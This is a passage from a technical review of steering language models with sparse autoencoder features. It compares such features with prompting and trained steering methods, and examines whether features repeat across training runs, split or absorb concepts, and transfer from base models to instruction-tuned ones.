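Heyman and Vandeputte started from how prompting works inside the model. They ran the same response with and without the steering prompt and compared the activations. The prompt changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained an edit whose strength depends on the activation:

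x′ = x + α · ReLU(x·w + b) · d

Here w and b determine how strongly to steer at each token, d is the steering vector, and α sets the overall strength. The edit has the same form as a single SAE feature, but is trained to reproduce the effect of a successful prompt rather than to reconstruct activations. The best version, A-PSR, applies such an edit at every layer.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
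|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| SAE feature, filtered by effect | not reported | 0.546 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.151 | 0.191 |

A-PSR led because its responses expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they were noticeably less relevant to the request. When Heyman and Vandeputte limited the edit to a single layer, A-PSR scored below prompting on both models.

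Steering can also supplement a prompt. In a test of formatting instructions, the prompt alone got Gemma-2-9B to comply 85.7% of the time. Adding a single-layer version of the trained edit raised this to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence.

### Counting more of the side effects

Prompting regains its lead when the evaluation covers more of what steering can damage. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the two Gemma models in October 2026. Their suite, SteerScope, keeps AxBench's three scores and adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, strict instruction following, truthfulness, social bias and responses to harmful requests. They averaged 11 measures of side effects into one score, where 0.10 means that performance fell, on average, by a tenth of a measure's range.

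No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without also causing greater combined side effects. On Gemma-2-9B, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.30 points and side effects by 0.12. To check whether the result depended on weighting all side effects equally, the team tried a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no method beat the prompt on both counts. When the weights were concentrated on a few measures, that share fell to about 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one, so the result might differ for an application where only one or two kinds of side effects matter. Someone who wants the concept expressed more strongly than a prompt achieves may also accept the extra side effects.

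Yang and colleagues also gave the smaller model requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, after training and tuning in English. Prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall score, A-PSR kept 92% and difference-in-means kept 46%. The concept usually still appeared, but most methods damaged relevance and fluency more than in English. This comparison excludes SAE features because it only includes methods that improved the English score by at least 0.1. SteerScope also takes its concepts from Neuronpedia, so poor labels affect its results for features too.

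Yang and colleagues describe three other, narrower benchmarks from 2026. SteeringSafety tests whether steering one safety-related behaviour changes others, FaithSteer-BENCH tests how reliable steering is at one fixed strength as conditions change, and CLaS-Bench covers steering in 32 languages.

In the most favourable recent result for sparse autoencoders, *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered Gemma-2-9B with 100 features at once and scored higher than a prompted instruction in five of the seven modes it tested. But the steering scores are the best from a search over 17 strengths and two settings of another parameter, restricted to outputs with a high format score, whereas a prompt has no strength to search over. The result shows that a good combination exists. Choosing the strength on a separate set of requests would give stronger evidence that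 someone could find such a combination in advance.

A single labelled feature therefore steers much less well than prompting. Careful selection brings it roughly level with LoRA on AxBench, where only methods trained for steering have beaten prompting. All of these comparisons use models of at most 9 billion parameters. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and could not steer it well with the public dictionaries. Results on the two Gemma models suggest that prompting's advantage over single features grows with model size, since the gap at layer 20 was 0.58 on the smaller model and 0.88 on the larger. The trend is less clear for the best of the trained methods, since HyperSteer stayed just ahead of prompting on both models while A-PSR's lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.05.

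## Checking whether a dictionary's features are repeatable and complete

Some of the low scores for feature steering may come from faults in the dictionary rather than from the choice of feature or steering strength. A dictionary is trained to rebuild activations from a few features, and many different dictionaries can do that about equally well. One might have a sailing feature, another might have only features for yachts and regattas, and a third might have none of these. Researchers can check for such faults in several ways, most of which don't require steering.

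### Matching features from two training runs

The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so feature 12 in one training run has no connection with feature 12 in the next. To compare two runs, researchers have to pair the features up. They measure how alike two features are by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the features point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The standard Hungarian algorithm then matches each feature in the first dictionary with a different feature in the second, making the total similarity as high as possible. Without this one-to-one rule, a single broad "boats" feature could be matched with separate features for sailing, rowing and harbours.

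Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this pairing with the encoder directions and again with the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order, so that only the random starting weights differed. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others.

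A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, but it is a lenient standard for steering. In Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. If a new feature's direction has a similarity of 0.7 to the original, steering 10 units along it moves the activation 7 units along the original direction and about 7 units perpendicular to it. The original label might still fit the new feature, but the strength setting and the tests for side effects might no longer apply.

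Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it, because most reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Very small dictionaries are more repeatable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a 15-feature dictionary whose retrained versions matched at 93.3%.

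| Work | Model | Features in the dictionary | Share that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The rows differ in more than dictionary size. For example, Gerasimov's team compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test. But when Paulo and Belrose changed only the size of the Pythia dictionaries, larger dictionaries also overlapped less. Overlap rose with longer training and was higher for the older ReLU design than for TopK.

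The amount of training data matters too. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its features with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. Two of the three matched feature pairs they print have the same feature number in both dictionaries, so the runs probably began from the same random weights. The overlap might have been lower with different starting weights.

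Common features are more repeatable than rare ones. In Gerasimov's experiment, stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. The unstable features tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy, but a feature with a convincing description can still fail to repeat. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but the feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

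Comparisons between public dictionaries can also mislead. Google's team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Features may therefore match across that collection partly because of the shared seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting a dictionary's stability across seeds alongside its reconstruction loss.

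### Feature splitting

A feature can appear in every run and still cover only part of a concept. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow features, such as algebra and geometry, where a smaller one has a single broad feature, such as mathematics. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for a feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to words beginning with L and found two, one for the lower-case letter and one for the capital.

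To detect splits, researchers train a simple classifier to recognise a concept from one feature, then from two, and so on. If the second feature makes the classifier much better, the dictionary has probably split the concept between the two features.

When a dictionary splits a concept into several features, someone reading the model's activity can use all of them, but steering with one feature adds only its part of the concept. For example, if a dictionary has split sailing into yachts, naval history and regattas, turning up the regatta feature will fill a bedtime story with races, and turning it up further won't bring in the rest of the subject.

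### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature is still there and its label looks right. Chanin and colleagues studied it with spelling, where the correct answer is always known. For example, "short" begins with S, so the narrow concept (the word "short") never appears without the broad one (words beginning with S).

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and what is specific to "short" as (0, 1). The activation for "sail" is then (1, 0) and the activation for "short" is (1, 1). A dictionary with those two directions rebuilds "short" with both features active at 1, for a total activation of 2. Another dictionary could keep the S feature but switch it off for "short", and give that word its own feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71). That single feature rebuilds (1, 1) with an activation of 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is lower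 and training favours the second dictionary. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in this kind of hierarchy, where one feature occurs only when another does, and they saw it happen in a toy dictionary with four features. When the four true features occurred independently, the dictionary recovered them perfectly.

In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 seems to detect words beginning with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", where feature 1085, which responds to forms of that word, is active instead. Feature 1085 points only slightly towards S, with a similarity of 0.12 to a separately trained S detector, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Removing feature 1085 damaged the model's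 ability to name the word's first letter. Removing all of the feature except its S component had no significant effect.

The consequences for steering depend on the edit:

- Adding the broad feature's direction should still work. In the toy dictionary that direction was correct, and only the encoder had a gap.
- Clamping the broad feature to zero does nothing where the narrow feature has taken over. A developer who suppressed an "insults" feature could miss any insult that had a feature of its own.
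- Clamping the broad feature to a high value can overshoot, because the encoder reads zero and the code adds the full amount to a concept that is already present.
- Adding the narrow feature's direction brings in some of the broad concept. In the toy case, 7.1 of every 10 units go towards S. For feature 1085 it is about 1.2, which is probably tolerable at low strengths.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in dictionaries that were larger or allowed fewer active features. Their measure counts only clear-cut cases, so it probably underestimates the rate for spelling. How often absorption affects topics or tones of voice is less certain.

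### Whether any dictionary size gives basic units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) concluded that there is probably no dictionary size at which the features are both complete and impossible to divide further. They looked for one between small dictionaries, which can leave things out, and large ones, which can split them up.

Their first method, stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the feature carries information the smaller dictionary lacked; if it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which is now counted twice. They tested eight GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 features. The 1,536-feature dictionary had 657 features with no close counterpart in the 768-feature one, including one for the phrase "make sure". When a dictionary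 has no feature for a concept, anyone steering towards that concept has to use a similar feature instead, and its label may hide the difference.

The second method tests whether the features in a large dictionary can be broken into smaller parts. Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 decoder directions of one dictionary and trained a second sparse autoencoder to rebuild each one from a few parts. The second autoencoder broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model shown descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

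Sparsity again favours learning combinations when the dictionary is large. With three colours and three shapes, six features can describe any coloured shape, but two must be active each time. With nine features such as "blue square", only one must be active. Steering with a combined feature brings in all its parts, so pushing a physics explanation towards Einstein may also push it towards Germany. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

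### Comparison with random dictionaries

A dictionary with tens of thousands of directions will contain some that look useful only by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a dictionary's apparent quality could be due to chance.

They began with artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. The dictionaries had the right number of features and the right sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. A dictionary can therefore rebuild activations well even when most of its directions are wrong, especially for rare concepts. TopK did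 best here, but Paulo and Belrose found it less repeatable than ReLU, so repeatability and accuracy have to be tested separately.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the team compared normal dictionaries with three kinds whose training was restricted. In the first, the decoder directions were random and stayed fixed while the encoder learned. In the second, the encoder directions were random and fixed. In the third, called soft-frozen, the decoder directions started random and could change, but had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values. The team trained all the dictionaries in the table on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

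| Dictionary | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Causal editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.73, up to 0.78 with more active features |
| Random decoder | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The editing test swaps feature activations between two inputs, such as Paris and Tokyo. A perfect edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. Results for labels were similar to those for edits, with labels for soft-frozen features predicting the features' activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for normal features.

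Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests can't certify that a dictionary has found meaningful features, and the evidence is strong for tests of labels and reconstruction. But the soft-frozen dictionary, which comes closest to normal ones, is less random than its name suggests. A direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its start can still have a learned component of length 0.6. By comparison, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.1 to a given concept in this model by chance. So the soft-frozen result mainly shows that directions need not move far to become useful. The editing score was clearly below normal with truly random directions, though still surprisingly high. The editing test also lets a trained selector combine many features, so it is a poor guide to what one feature can do.

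A steering experiment suggests that learned directions do differ from random ones. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, pushed the activations of Qwen3-1.7B strongly against three features at once. Recipes and instructions for changing a tyre turned into placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with only 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount. The contrast also held on a Gemma and a Llama model. The learned directions evidently affect something these models rely on, but it is much easier to cause distinctive damage than a wanted change.

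### The case for stable, basic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that features need not depend as heavily on how a dictionary is trained as the results so far suggest. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, called atoms, with only a few active for any text. They prove that if the atoms occur in enough different combinations, no dictionary other than the set of atoms describes the representations both exactly and as compactly. A smaller exact dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many active features.

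Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom and only approximate the activations. Peng and colleagues' main result, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms outside the m commonest. A well-trained dictionary of size m recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and rarer atoms qualify. On this account a larger dictionary keeps the common atoms and adds rarer ones. The theorem requires the dictionary to allow the right number of active features, and it assumes that any atom sometimes appears without any other. A further theorem deals with hierarchies such as "short" and "starts with S".

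The theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features.

1. *Many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.* In the two models they used, 73% and 69% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 features had a match in all five larger dictionaries.
2. *Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features that are common in both.* Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, the figure was at most 15% and usually about 1%.
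3. *A large enough dictionary should contain both broad features and their narrower versions.* On first letters, places and biological species, recovery was best at the two largest sizes.

The third result is directly relevant to splitting and absorption. In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the feature for words beginning with "a" was active on only 24% of the words beginning with "ab", compared with 95% in the largest dictionary. Peng and colleagues attribute the dip to medium-sized dictionaries learning "molecules", directions that mix a broad atom with a narrow one. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features as the largest, so splitting may come mostly from a sparsity limit that is too tight. That could also explain some of Leask's results, since those GPT-2 dictionaries had only about 35 to 44 active features at every size.

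These experiments used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for search and comparison. Such models don't write text, so nobody could use these features to steer their writing. Peng and colleagues leave the residual stream to later work. The molecule analysis also treats the largest dictionary's features as atoms, which assumes that an even larger dictionary would not split them further.

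The two sides disagree more about how to interpret the data than about the data itself. In the Pythia dictionaries that Paulo and Belrose trained, the share of features shared between training runs fell as the dictionaries grew, but the number shared can still rise. They found that 42% of features were shared in a dictionary of 32,768, or about 13,800 features, and 30% in one of about 131,000, or about 39,000 features, though the second figure comes from a different model. A larger dictionary can therefore contain many more repeatable features, even though any one feature in it is less likely to be repeatable. This favours large dictionaries for steering, provided that someone checks the chosen feature against a second training run.

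### Whether an unrepeatable feature can still steer

A feature that would not appear in any other training run can still steer a model, but the evidence on how well such features usually steer is indirect.

Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries with few matching features could score about equally well on editing tests. On the Paris and Tokyo test, one ReLU dictionary for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.657 after training on 5 million tokens and 0.641 after 500 million. Different sets of features can evidently do the same job, at least when the test allows features to be combined.

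Gerasimov's team switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for the unstable features' lower activity, and this still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than switching off the stable ones. These results only show what happens when features are removed. Steering usually raises a feature far above its normal level, so a feature that contributes little in ordinary text might still have a strong effect.

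The same study suggests why unstable features need not be noise. Individual ones appeared in some runs and not others, but together they filled much the same region of activation space in every run. Different dictionaries may describe that region using different directions, just as two maps of the same ground can use different axes. If so, someone who loses an unstable feature when retraining might be able to rebuild its direction from several new ones.

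Repeatability doesn't guarantee good steering either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many different contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. Few features changed the scores in a consistent direction. For instance, the effects of features that help the model copy a word depended on which word it was copying. Such a feature could appear in every training run and have an accurate label, yet still not steer the model predictably.

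*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the number and closeness of a feature's neighbours in the dictionary partly predict how strongly it must be applied to steer the model. The link was moderate on two Gemma models and weaker on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-8B, these measures predicted only whether a feature could steer at all.

### Dictionaries from base models on instruction-tuned models

Developers usually train a base model on large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Many dictionaries are trained on the base model, but people mostly want to steer the later version. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, OpenAI's researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to versions with further training.

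To test whether a dictionary trained on a base model still fits after the model is tuned for chat or instructions, researchers replace the tuned model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. On average the fit is good. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a base dictionary raised the prediction loss by 0.863 on base Gemma-2-2B and by 0.886 on the chat version. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports a smaller increase on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B (0.090) than on the base model (0.162), but warns that the chat text may have been less sensitive to errors. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studied a model that writes by filling in masked words, and found that base dictionaries transferred well at every layer tested except the deepest.

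An average over ordinary text can hide a poor fit for behaviours that later training added, such as refusing harmful requests, and these are often the ones people want to control. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base dictionaries for a Gemma model with versions trained further on chats. Their prediction losses were similar, but the base version rebuilt the model's refusal direction with a similarity of 0.86 to the original, and the chat version with 0.98. Every 10 units of steering with the rebuilt direction would include about 5 units of unrelated change for the base version and 2 for the chat version.

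A base dictionary is therefore a reasonable choice for a topic such as sailing, which the base model had already learned, but a riskier one for refusal, flattery or the way an assistant talks about itself. One precaution is to choose features by their activity on the instruction-tuned model's own replies, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did. Two of their three dictionaries came from base models, and both contained features that strongly changed how the instruction-tuned model wrote.

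## Training dictionaries with more repeatable and steerable features

The usual training loss does not fully determine which dictionary a run learns, so researchers have tried to narrow the possibilities by adding a term to the loss, restricting the weights or changing the training data. Most then measured how closely the dictionaries from two runs match, or how cleanly a dictionary separates concepts. Only a few steered a model with the new features and checked the output.

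### A penalty on the weights

Jedryszek and Crook made one of the simplest changes and also tested steering. They penalise large weights:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ_w(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries, and λ_w sets the size of the penalty. This is L2 regularization, a standard way to choose among many solutions that fit the data equally well. The loss has no sparsity term because the team used TopK dictionaries, which fix the number of active features directly. They also kept every decoder direction at length 1, which makes the decoder's part of the penalty constant, so the penalty shrinks only the encoder. If a feature helps reconstruction too little to offset the penalty on its encoder weights, those weights shrink towards zero and the feature stops being active.

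The team trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using three random starting points. They counted a feature as surviving if its encoder and decoder directions had a similarity above 0.1. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, the share of surviving features that the runs had in common rose from under 2% to about 35%. But only 1,699 features survived in the dictionary they later used for steering, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600.

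The penalty's effect also seems to depend on other design choices. In a trial on images of handwritten digits, it raised the shared fraction from 1.7% to 22.5% when the encoder and decoder started from the same directions and the decoder directions had a fixed length. Without those two choices, the fraction reached only 2.9%.

For the steering test, the team sampled 300 surviving features from each of two dictionaries, one trained with the penalty and one without, and had a language model label them. They steered three prompts with each labelled feature at a fixed strength of 5. GPT-5.1 compared the steered and unsteered texts and rated the change in their connection to the label from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no difference. A rating of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

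| | No penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving features | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Sampled features with a valid label | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Successful outputs | 57 of 900 (6.3%) | 72 of 555 (13.0%) |
| Success rate if unlabelled features count as failures | 6.3% | 8.0% |

The success rate doubled among features with valid labels. But more than a third of the features sampled from the penalised dictionary had no valid label. If those count as failures, the remaining gap is small enough to be due to chance.

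The team did not pair features across the two dictionaries, so the test can't show that any particular direction became better at steering. Jedryszek and Crook suggest that the penalty helps by removing redundant directions that would otherwise interfere. However, their edit uses only one decoder direction, which it adds to the activation, so deleting other features can't change its effect. Pruning could help only by changing the directions that remain or by leaving fewer poor ones to sample.

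They also suspect that an ordinary dictionary of about 1,500 features would learn much the same things, but they didn't train one for comparison. The comparison matters because small dictionaries tend to agree more between runs anyway.

Judging by the sample, the penalised dictionary has about 1,050 features with valid labels, compared with 16,384 in the ordinary one. So even at half the success rate, the ordinary dictionary probably contains several times as many features that can steer the model, though they are harder to find.

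The experiment used one very small model and one judge, and the judge did not score fluency. Even with the penalty, about seven in eight outputs from labelled features failed. The correlation between how well a label predicted a feature's activity and how well the feature steered rose from 0.06 to 0.14, which is still weak.

### Making separate runs agree

Dictionaries from different runs can agree without losing most of their features. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. The sailing feature in the earlier toy dictionary meets this condition, since (0, 1.25, 0) · (0.6, 0.8, 0) = 1. Adding 10 units of its decoder direction therefore raises the encoder's reading by exactly 10.

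In ordinary dictionaries, many features have a dot product near zero between their encoder and decoder directions, so the encoder hardly responds to the direction the decoder writes. Features with higher dot products were more likely to have a close match in another dictionary (a correlation of 0.65). Forcing the dot product to 1 made separate runs on Gemma-2-2B agree more closely throughout training. It also nearly eliminated dead features, which are never active and made up about 20% of a standard ReLU dictionary with 4,096 features. The tests covered reconstruction and the removal of unwanted concepts, but not steered text.

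Archetypal dictionaries restrict where the decoder directions can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build each direction as a weighted average of points from the data:

D = WC

Each direction in the dictionary is a weighted average of typical activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A clustering algorithm finds these activations before training, and the list then stays fixed. A relaxed version lets each direction move a short distance from its average. The constraint is meant to prevent directions unrelated to real activations, since pushing a model along such a direction may not affect anything the model uses. On DINOv2, a vision model, the average similarity between matched features in different runs was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK, and reconstruction was almost as good.

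Most of that agreement seems to come from the starting point. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that every archetypal run used the same cluster centres as its initial dictionary, while the TopK runs started from different random directions. The archetypal runs therefore agreed perfectly before training began. To separate the two causes, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary TopK dictionary the same cluster centres as its starting directions. On Pythia-160M they found:

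| Dictionary | Starting directions | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Shared cluster centres | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK | Shared cluster centres | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Dictionaries trained without the archetypal restriction agreed more closely with each other and reconstructed activations better. In another experiment, archetypal runs used different random starts. After 50 million tokens, the distance between them had fallen to about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary TopK runs. These results cover only one layer of a small language model and one class of images, so the restriction might do better in other settings.

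Starting dictionaries from the same initial values could still help someone who wants to reuse old labels after retraining. But if the dictionaries agree because of that shared start, their agreement is not evidence that the model uses those directions.

Choices like these make it hard to say which common design is most consistent. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found TopK more consistent than the standard design in the settings they selected, whereas Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent than ReLU. Both teams varied the starting weights and kept the order of the data fixed, so a difference in what they varied can't explain the conflict. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that different numbers of dead features may partly explain it. Dead features are unused random directions, so a dictionary full of them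 will look inconsistent unless researchers exclude them from the count.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka dictionaries, named after Russian nesting dolls, target splitting and absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary of 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B with four smaller dictionaries inside it. The first 2,048 features have to rebuild the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. The loss adds up the errors at all five sizes:

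loss = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

The earlier spelling example shows why this discourages absorption. The activation for "short" was (1, 1), with the first number standing for "starts with S". Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the S feature, (1, 0), and only a larger one contains the feature for "short". If the S feature switches off for "short", the smallest dictionary rebuilds (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If it stays on, the smallest dictionary rebuilds (1, 0), and the error is 1. In an ordinary dictionary, switching off the S feature adds no error, because the "short" feature can supply the S direction itself.

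When the S feature is on, the "short" feature only needs to add the missing (0, 1). This should make the effects of narrow features more specific, though perhaps also weaker. For example, steering with a regatta feature that carries none of the general sailing direction might produce text about races with little mention of the sea.

With 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active features per token instead of the number for each token. The Matryoshka dictionary needed an average of one feature per first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. Its drawbacks were modest. It explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. As dictionaries grew, most other designs got worse on many tests, while Matryoshka dictionaries usually stayed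 level or improved.

Bussmann and colleagues also tested whether switching off features removes one concept without affecting others. In one test, a classifier learned to recognise professions from biased examples, such as nurses who were always women. The researchers then switched off the features that represented gender and checked whether the classifier got better at recognising professions. Matryoshka dictionaries clearly beat the other designs. This is promising for suppressing features, but the team didn't test amplifying them.

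Even with nesting, useful features may differ between training runs or sparsity levels, as Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They train a Matryoshka dictionary, keep the features that matter most to the model's next-word predictions, and carry their encoder directions unchanged into the next round. According to Jedryszek and Crook, 197 of about 65,000 features lasted through the rounds. As with archetypal dictionaries, this is weaker evidence of repeatability than finding the same features in independent runs, because each round inherits encoder directions from the previous one.

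### Deciding what the dictionary must represent

Another approach is to train the dictionary on differences between the activations of two texts, as Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) do in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. One of their pairs is "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Subtracting one activation from the other cancels what the texts share, such as the round shape and the frame. The autoencoder is then trained to reconstruct the difference using as few changes as possible. The changes need no labels, and the texts can be paired at random.

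The aim is to stop features from mixing several concepts. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best solution gives each changing concept its own direction, though the order and scale of the directions remain undetermined. The proof assumes that the model represents concepts linearly. It also assumes that the directions of the changing concepts are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than an activation has dimensions. The text pairs must also vary enough to tell concepts apart. If texts that differ in language always differ in gender too, no method could separate the two concepts using those pairs.

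The benefit was largest on artificial data with correlated concepts, where the learned features scored 0.90 for matching the true concepts, compared with 0.58 for Google's public dictionary. On examples of refusal, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.62 and 0.61. The team mostly judged steering by whether the vector pointed in the same direction as the true difference between two activations, which gives little information about the text a model would write.

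They ran one small test on generated text. They steered Gemma from prompts such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced..." and counted the pronouns. Their vector produced mostly female pronouns at a lower strength than the vector from Google's dictionary. But they steered at the last layer, after which the model does little more than convert the activation into word scores. Steering there works almost like directly raising the scores of "she" and "her", so the test provides little evidence about steering a topic or tone that later layers would have to develop. A lower strength is also not an advantage in itself, because a longer vector needs a smaller multiplier.

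Concept-bottleneck dictionaries include the user's own list of concepts. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) started with a Matryoshka dictionary of 65,536 features for an image encoder. An image encoder turns pictures into activations for other models to use. The dictionary lacked between 27% and 45% of the concepts in two lists related to its training images. They removed the features that scored lowest on interpretability and steerability combined, then trained a small extra set of features to match the missing concepts. One term in the loss rewards features whose effect can be recovered when someone turns them up.

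Steerability was measured by showing a blank white image to a model that answers questions about pictures, holding one feature at a fixed value and asking for a one-word description. A feature scored well if the answer was close in meaning to its label. Only 19% of the original features were above average on both interpretability and steerability. About 17% would have been if the two properties were unrelated, so a feature's interpretability was almost no guide to whether it could steer the model.

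The new dictionaries raised steerability by an average of 14.5% across models that describe images and models that generate them. Some of the gain probably comes from removing the lowest-scoring features. The results also concern image content, and naming an object in one word is much easier than working it into a fluent paragraph. Kulkarni and colleagues mention a similar method for text models, AlignSAE, which adds labelled concepts but keeps the weak features.

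### Whether better scores carry over to use

For years, designers mainly tried to improve reconstruction at a given level of sparsity. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared designs on a wider set of tests and found that such improvements were a poor guide to usefulness. Newer designs clearly improved on ReLU dictionaries by some measures, but Matryoshka dictionaries were far better at separating concepts even though they reconstructed activations slightly less well.

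SAEBench's main quality tests measure how well features detect concepts, how well labels predict feature activity, and what happens when researchers remove or swap features. None of these tests rates the free text a model writes under steering. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds that the field progresses through small comparisons on such tests, and later work builds on the winning designs. If a test ranks dictionaries badly, the error can spread to many later designs.

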